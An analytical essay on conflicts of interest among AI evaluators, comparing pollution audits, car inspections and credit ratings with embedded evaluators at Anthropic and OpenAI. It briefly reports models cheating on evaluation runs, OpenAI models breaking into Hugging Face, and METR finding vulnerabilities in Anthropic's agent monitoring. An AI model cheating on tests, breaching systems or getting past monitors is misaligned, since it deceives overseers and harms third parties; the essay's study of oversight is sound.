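The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The scheme had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

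Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

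- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old rules. The results for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, show how the auditors had been misreporting:

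| Share of particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old rules, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New rules, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

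Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cleaned up. The drop was clear for water pollution but not for air, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's habit of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The regulator did use such penalties, and had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

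In the inequality, random assignment and central payment push *d* towards zero, rechecks raise *q*, and better pay gives an auditor more to lose. The experiment's main limit is that it tested these four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks.

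Weaker reforms, such as limiting how long an auditor can stay with a plant, may not be enough. Gujarat's old rules already included such a limit, but a departing auditor still needed other plants to hire it.

### Car inspections in New York

Having more evaluators won't necessarily make them compete to be the most trusted. Competition made New York's car inspectors more lenient. Private garages there test cars' emissions for a price the state fixes at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing more cars.

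*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Most facilities also do repairs, so losing a customer can cost them more than the test fee. The paper cites repair and service costs of $2,200 a year for one common car and a typical margin of 50 per cent, so a loyal customer might be worth $1,100 a year in profit. A fall of 5 percentage points in the chance of keeping that customer would cost the facility $55, twice the higher test fee. By comparison, the state suspended or revoked 175 licences in 2010, equal to about 1.5 per cent of the facilities in the study.

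Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers allowed for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since 7 per cent of cars failed, one more competitor nearby led to passes for just over one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had a larger effect than later ones.

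The average effect is small, and the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates without seeing any mechanic do it. Busy areas could also differ from quiet ones in ways that the data don't capture. But several comparisons support their explanation:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
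- New facilities, which most needed customers, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones.

The most useful comparison for AI is between older and newer cars, which were tested under different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. Inspectors could accept two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so clearing the computer worked better on older cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Making the test harder to manipulate seems to have removed most of the harm from competition, even though drivers still chose their inspectors.

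### Competition among credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators because their work involves more judgment. They grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the grade. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, but between 1997 and 2007 Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth to about a third.

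Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of one grade for about one company in five. With stricter controls, the estimate fell to one company in nine and was only weakly significant.

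Ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, where Fitch had a small market share, low-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated ones to default within three years, but where its share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The interest rates investors demanded became less closely linked to ratings too.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is reputation. An agency that expects large future profits has a lot to lose from an inaccurate rating. If a competitor will take some of those profits anyway, the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. So competition can lower *P* as well as raise *d*.

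Other economists dispute the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Even if they are right that competition did not inflate ratings, the loss of predictive power still needs an explanation. Evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share.

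Competition can work well under other conditions. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which it improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors who use those forecasts indirectly pay the analysts, who soon find out whether they were right. But a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating, so a generous rating agency can go a long time without anyone proving it wrong.

### What carries over to AI

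AI evaluators share the basic conflict in all three studies, since the party under examination can influence whether the examiner gets more work, and outsiders bear much of the harm if the examiner is lenient. The cases differ in how easily someone else can find out the truth:

| Case | Who can take business away | How others can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | The plant | A second reading, usually within two weeks |
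| Car inspections | The driver | A second test of the same car |
| Credit ratings | The borrower | Defaults, often years later |
| AI evaluations | The developer | A repeat test for some abilities, but no agreed answer for many judgments |

A pollution reading can be checked by measuring again. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. Some AI results can be checked in a similar way. If an evaluator reports that a particular prompt gets past a model's safeguards, another team can try the same prompt, provided the developer has kept the same version of the model and its filters.

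Honest evaluators can disagree by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack once in 200 attempts on average, and two teams each try it 200 times. There is a 46 per cent chance that one team sees at least one success and the other sees none. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of leniency. Duflo and colleagues could detect leniency because they compared hundreds of readings and the errors mostly favoured the audited plants.

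Many of the most important questions about AI safety can't be settled by repeating a measurement. Two experts can see the same test results and disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR published all the estimates, but an evaluator that wanted to please a developer could have published only the most convenient one, and anyone who rechecked it using the same counting rule would have confirmed it.

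This also makes it hard to copy the practice of paying evaluators for accuracy. Without a true value to check results against, a fund could only reward evaluators for agreeing with a second team, which would encourage them to think alike. The New York result suggests the more modest step of having evaluators fix the method and the counting rules before they see the results, where possible, so that a developer has less to influence.

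An AI evaluator also depends more on each client than a garage does on each driver. It has only a few frontier developers to work for, and losing one could cost it a third of its income. But reporters and rival evaluators would probably notice if a large developer dropped a well-known critic, while a driver can switch garages without attracting attention.

Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them based on honest reports. Better incentives for AI evaluators would produce better reports, but developers would still need a reason to act on them.

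### Who pays AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues describe two ways AI evaluators get work from developers. Some developers voluntarily give an evaluator access, and others commission and pay for an evaluation.

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that refuses fees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it doesn't take funding from frontier developers. But METR has acknowledged receiving free model access and computing credits from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are useful to an organisation that studies frontier models, and the companies can withdraw them.

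Curi reports no similar statement from Apollo Research or SecureBio, so specialist evaluators may not all work on METR's terms. Nonprofit status wouldn't settle the question, since a nonprofit can charge for testing too.

At the commercial end of the market, Anthropic worked with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Many other companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients.

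A large firm can better afford to lose one evaluation contract than a small one can, but it may have other business with the same client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. For a consulting firm that evaluates AI, *V* should include any advice and software projects the developer could give it, as well as the next evaluation.

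Readers could in theory pay for evaluations, as investors once paid for credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn note that rating agencies began charging borrowers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share reports without paying. A public AI safety report has the same problem, because anyone can read it for free.

Donors, rather than developers, have paid for some evaluation work. Koivula and Tlaie call this support unpredictable and too small for a large system of evaluators, and propose that a pooled fund choose and pay assessors. Donations reduce an evaluator's need for developers' money, but the evaluator still has to persuade developers to grant access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, yet the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers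 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Demand for evaluations may soon grow quickly. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. With more work available, an evaluator gains more from a developer's repeat business but also loses more if its reputation is ruined, so growth alone doesn't make leniency more attractive. Leniency is a greater danger if evaluators expect the boom to be short, because they then have more to gain from pleasing clients now than from being trusted later.

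### Shared staff and shared beliefs

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer could still see a model much as the developer does. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warned of a "monoculture" in which both hold similar views of AI's dangers.

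Shared blind spots differ from the repeat-business problem because they affect even evaluators who want nothing from the developer. Suppose that two evaluators each miss 30 per cent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 18 per cent. Hiring a second evaluator then helps much less, and paying both from an independent fund wouldn't fix this.

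Shared beliefs can also determine which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the field concentrates on catastrophic risks and the abilities of frontier models, and gives too little attention to how AI affects workers, customers and public services in ordinary use. They want evaluation teams to include people who know the settings where an AI system operates, such as people with disabilities on a team testing accessibility.

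Staff moves between developers and evaluators can also create financial ties. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own its shares, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell them for some time. An evaluator may also hope for a job at a company it tests. Evaluators with either tie could still truthfully say that the developer has never paid for an evaluation.

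By September 2026 these ties had become a political issue. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI catastrophe. They also pointed to personal connections. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, the OpenAI foundation's new director, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

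METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that the investigator's spouse was an OpenAI director at the time, but it doesn't rule out an earlier interest in the appointment. Curi gives no evidence that such an interest affected the findings. AI companies and safety officials argued more broadly that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

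The critics' two complaints imply different errors. Close ties to a developer might make an evaluator too forgiving, while a strong belief in catastrophe might make it too quick to see danger. An evaluator could have both biases, but they don't reliably cancel out. For example, it might search hard for signs that a model could take over the world and pay little attention to the harm the model does when a benefits office uses it.

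Strong convictions may also protect an evaluator from commercial pressure. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) found in a theoretical model that markets with many small competing firms can resist misconduct if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. A person who entered the field out of fear of an AI disaster might refuse to soften a warning even if softening it would win more work.

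Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators may have opinions about AI, but want them to keep those opinions from determining the findings. They note that forensic scientists had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions didn't prevent bias. Recruiting from more professions would also help, though it takes time to train people who can test a frontier model.

Some of the alternatives under discussion in Washington would bring in businesses that already evaluate AI for clients. Their staff might have different backgrounds and beliefs from METR's, but many of these businesses would also need the developer to hire them again.

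## Developers' control over what evaluators see and publish

A consulting firm with no personal ties to frontier developers would still need a developer to give it access. The developer would also decide which systems the firm could examine and, often, which findings it could publish. These two powers became more important in 2026, when evaluators began working inside frontier developers as well as testing models from outside.

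### What each level of access lets an outsider check

Anyone with a customer account can check claims about a product on sale, such as whether it refuses a particular dangerous request, and the developer can't edit the findings. But these checks happen after release, and a failed attack doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or a filter stopped it.

With early access to an unreleased model, an evaluator can check claims about its abilities before customers get it, though the results may still be imprecise. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. Three months later, METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read the reasoning the model writes out before answering. METR still relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on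 information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It used its own tests only to supplement that evidence.

A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to help. To find out, an evaluator needs a version that the developer has trained not to refuse or left without filters. METR and SecureBio have tested such versions, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the governance institute GovAI. Such tests let evaluators check the claim that a model would do little harm even if someone broke its safeguards or stole it.

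Internal documents and interviews let an outsider check whether a company's evidence supports its published argument. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator with access only to the model could have confirmed the conclusion without noticing how weak the company's case for it was.

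An evaluator who sees the private version of a report can also compare it with the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such comparison. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up of its research from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2.

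A company's documents mostly show how it intends to work. To find out whether its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, an evaluator has to test the live systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a monitor can work perfectly and still miss a model misbehaving in one team's tools because it doesn't cover them.

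### The first evaluators inside

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR reported finding several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed some of them, and METR thought none severely undermined the company's main claims about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

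The exercise made Anthropic safer, but the public learned little from it. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version. The secrecy is easy to defend, since a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past it. But because of it, outsiders must trust METR's judgment of how serious the weaknesses were.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Investigators in that position can describe what a model did from the records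 they receive, but they can't rerun the model to test an explanation of why.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was the first to provide it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators got this access in October and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

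The terms changed substantially. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR staff members, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The company did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

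A developer can have still more influence over a summary in its own system card. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR discloses this process above the summary, whereas most system cards tell readers less about who wrote what.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Each of the four organizations works on an agreed subject and can publish its findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication under its terms.

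The evaluators' scopes differ a great deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities, though only within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

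The table compares these agreements with those at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Scope | People and time | Power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic, published October 2026 | One section of an internal risk report | Three authors, a "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | How much AI speeds up the company's research | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say so and say whether it mattered |
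| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Six people, meant to be ongoing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delay, but not for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
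| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions and delay; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run, then a test of monitoring | Two assessments planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delay |
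| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Continuing collaboration | The same general terms; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

If Apollo's six people all work full time, their pilot will take about 100 person-weeks. METR's study at Anthropic took about 27, and the March pilot took 3. So the evaluators now have much more time, at least for the subjects their agreements cover.

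The most restrictive term in the table is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one such model but can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. Under this rule, an evaluator who had found the danger in the unreleased prototype before the Hugging Face breach could have told OpenAI but not Hugging Face.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one important exception: the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This gives the committee a source of information other than management and staff. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee.

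Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo has a list of approved OpenAI employees, and if anyone else contacts its team, it has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive.

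OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges the lack of standards for what these evaluators should see and how they should report.

Evaluators also have difficulty publishing what a developer's employees tell them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can use something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also means Apollo can't publish an awkward fact it knows only from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, so refusing has a downside for OpenAI.

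OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, an allegation they dispute. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and it would be reluctant to host evaluators if it thought they collected secrets through unofficial channels. But an embedded evaluator is most useful when staff mention problems that nobody wrote down. Whether or not the allegation is true, employees who saw their colleagues dismissed may tell the next evaluator less.

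### METR's report of 5 November

METR's study of Anthropic shows what an evaluator with closer access can learn and how much of that it can publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

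METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimates behind this conclusion vary with the method:

| Method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's index of many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
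| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. Readers can't easily reach either judgment by testing a model, because both depend on how the company uses its models and how fast its research is moving.

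METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

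METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Redacting such evidence deprives readers of more than redacting a plain measurement would, because another expert would probably have read a plain measurement as METR did. A second expert might reasonably have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5 from the ambiguous evidence, but outside experts can't see it to make their own estimates.

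### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its October announcement, Anthropic said it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

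The concern about helping other developers deserves some weight even from a reader who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits. If a company has found a way to double the speed of its research, publishing the method would probably help its rivals do the same. In most of the racing models, a closer race is more dangerous. But the same redaction protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. An evaluator can help by assessing the redactions as well as disclosing them. METR did something like this in March, when it saw the unredacted text of a report on sabotage and discussed the redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

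A contract's wording is a poor predictor of how much a company will remove. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The heavily redacted study was the one that went deepest into how a company does its research.

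I would expect this to recur.

Evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets, and rivals would most like to read evidence of how fast a company is moving. Market pressure therefore gives companies a reason to limit what evaluators publish, even when the companies have nothing embarrassing to hide.

### What closer access costs

Evaluators promise secrecy in exchange for access to models. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including who developed it and when it is being evaluated, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers could hardly share such models without these rules, but the rules also keep colleagues from criticising each other's work, which is one of the main ways researchers catch mistakes.

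Evaluators who work alongside developers also become familiar with them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw over such ties. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

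The last objection is hard to answer, because these voluntary arrangements don't oblige Anthropic to keep METR or act on its findings. But METR does seem to provide some meaningful check. In November, it told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and that the company had withheld most of the key evidence. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have written something milder. Still, readers can't tell from published criticism whether METR softened other criticisms.

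Some invented figures show how much of the benefit depends on publication. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and that no evaluator raises false alarms:

| Evaluator | Flaws found | Bad findings published | Reader's estimate after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through an interface | 30% | All | 15% |
| Embedded | 80% | All | 5% |
| Embedded | 80% | Half | 13% |

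If secrecy or goodwill keeps half of the embedded evaluator's bad findings from being published, the public loses about four-fifths of what it would have gained from the closer access. The developer still hears about every flaw the evaluator finds and can fix it, as Anthropic did with some of the weaknesses that METR found in March. The example also assumes that readers can't tell when something is missing. An evaluator with the right to say that a redaction affected its conclusions can at least keep readers from assuming that it found no problems.

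### Proposed terms for embedded evaluators

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with it.
2. Developers host several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
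3. Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, methods and terms. Redactions protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and the process has a time limit.
4. Developers can't retaliate against unflattering findings, whether by lawsuits or by cutting off funds.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

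GovAI's paper also recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Developers should tell the evaluator why they refuse any request for access, and should publish which recommendations they will adopt. Serious concerns that a developer leaves unresolved should go to its board and, if nothing else works, to a government body.

OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions. They involve several organisations, and Transluce has editorial control and a route to the board. But the pilots clearly fall short on access, and a six-week or four-month pilot isn't continuous. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer on access and duration. Anthropic's November redactions are harder to judge, because the company could argue that they all protected a critical interest in intellectual property, and the letter doesn't name anyone to decide whether that is true.

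*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) also makes the point that better access doesn't guarantee a useful result. During the six-day investigation at OpenAI, experts worked on site but couldn't query the model. An embedded assessment counts as evidence only if readers know which claim the evaluators tested, what they saw and what they asked for but didn't get. Transluce has agreed to publish all of this about its own pilot, so even if its report has large gaps, readers should be able to see where they are.

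## When customers, insurers and courts reward verification

An embedded evaluator takes up a developer's staff time, exposes some confidential information and may delay a launch. A developer might still invite one in if customers paid more for a model that an evaluator had checked, insurers charged less to cover it, or courts treated the developer more leniently. With enough rewards of that kind, competition would push developers towards independent oversight.

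Safety can also be profitable without oversight. A model that causes fewer accidents saves its developer money even if nobody outside the company knows why it is safer. A reputation for safety wins customers whether or not the developer deserves it. An independent check brings the developer a further financial benefit only if someone, such as a customer, insurer or court, treats companies better for having been checked.

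### Why a safer model can sell for more

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a formal model to argue that profit-seeking can produce safety. In the model, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces the bad publicity or the fine. Each agency will therefore pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

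The developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each business over the fee, each business adds safety training of its own, and the businesses compete for customers. A business's cost per unit sold is:

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses and *k* is the amount the business adds. The exponent ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's data because it fits the business's task less well, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data increases. *a* is the cost that remains however much data there is, and *b* is the accident cost that more data can reduce.

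A business adds data until the next piece costs as much as it saves. Unless the developer has already gone further, the total comes to:

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ (lambda) is the price of a piece of data, and *A* is how much profit a business loses when its unit cost rises. With *m* businesses, a market of size *M*, and products whose similarity γ (gamma) runs from 0 to 1:

A = 2(2 + γ(m−2))Mq / [(2−γ)(2 + γ(m−1))], where q = (1−a−w)/(2 + γ(m−1))

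*w* is the cost of running the model, and *q* is roughly how much each business sells per consumer. Competition raises safety because a business with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, so a saving is worth more to that business than to the industry as a whole.

The table applies the formulas to an invented market where γ is 0.5, β is 1, a + w is 0.3 and bM/λ is 1 million. The figures are amounts of safety data, and only their relative sizes matter.

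| Competing businesses | What each business chooses | Best for the industry's profit | Best for profit and consumers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 547 | 473 | 626 |
| 4 | 478 | 338 | 507 |
| 8 | 393 | 215 | 388 |

Businesses always do more verification than would maximise the industry's profit. But each business does less as the number of rivals grows, because it has less profit to protect. With two or four businesses, the amount of verification is too low when consumers' gains from cheaper products are included.

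The developer gets paid for safety through the fee. Under a flat subscription, it receives a share φ (phi) of whatever each business gains from using the model. While businesses are still adding data of their own, it chooses:

n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

λₚ is the developer's own price for data. More customers mean more safety training, since one round of training helps them all. But the developer bears the whole cost and collects only part of the gain. If φ and ρ are both one half, it does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, and the businesses make up the difference at greater expense.

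Tsoy assumes that the businesses are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, and that accidents are small and frequent enough for more data to reduce them predictably. The model explicitly leaves out catastrophes. It also has no release date, so a developer can't gain by launching a month early, the incentive that caused the problem in Choi and colleagues' model. Tsoy also assumes that every business knows how much safety training the developer has done.

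### Harm to people outside the sale

The accident cost *b* includes only the business's own losses. It leaves out external harm, such as when a criminal uses the model to break into a stranger's computer, and the stranger has no part in the bargaining over the fee.

Tsoy shows in an extension how to count harm to consumers that fines don't cover, and harm to bystanders could presumably be counted the same way. If other people bear nine times as much of the preventable accident cost as the businesses do in the market with four businesses, the best amount of safety data for society rises from 507 to 1,434, but the businesses still choose 478.

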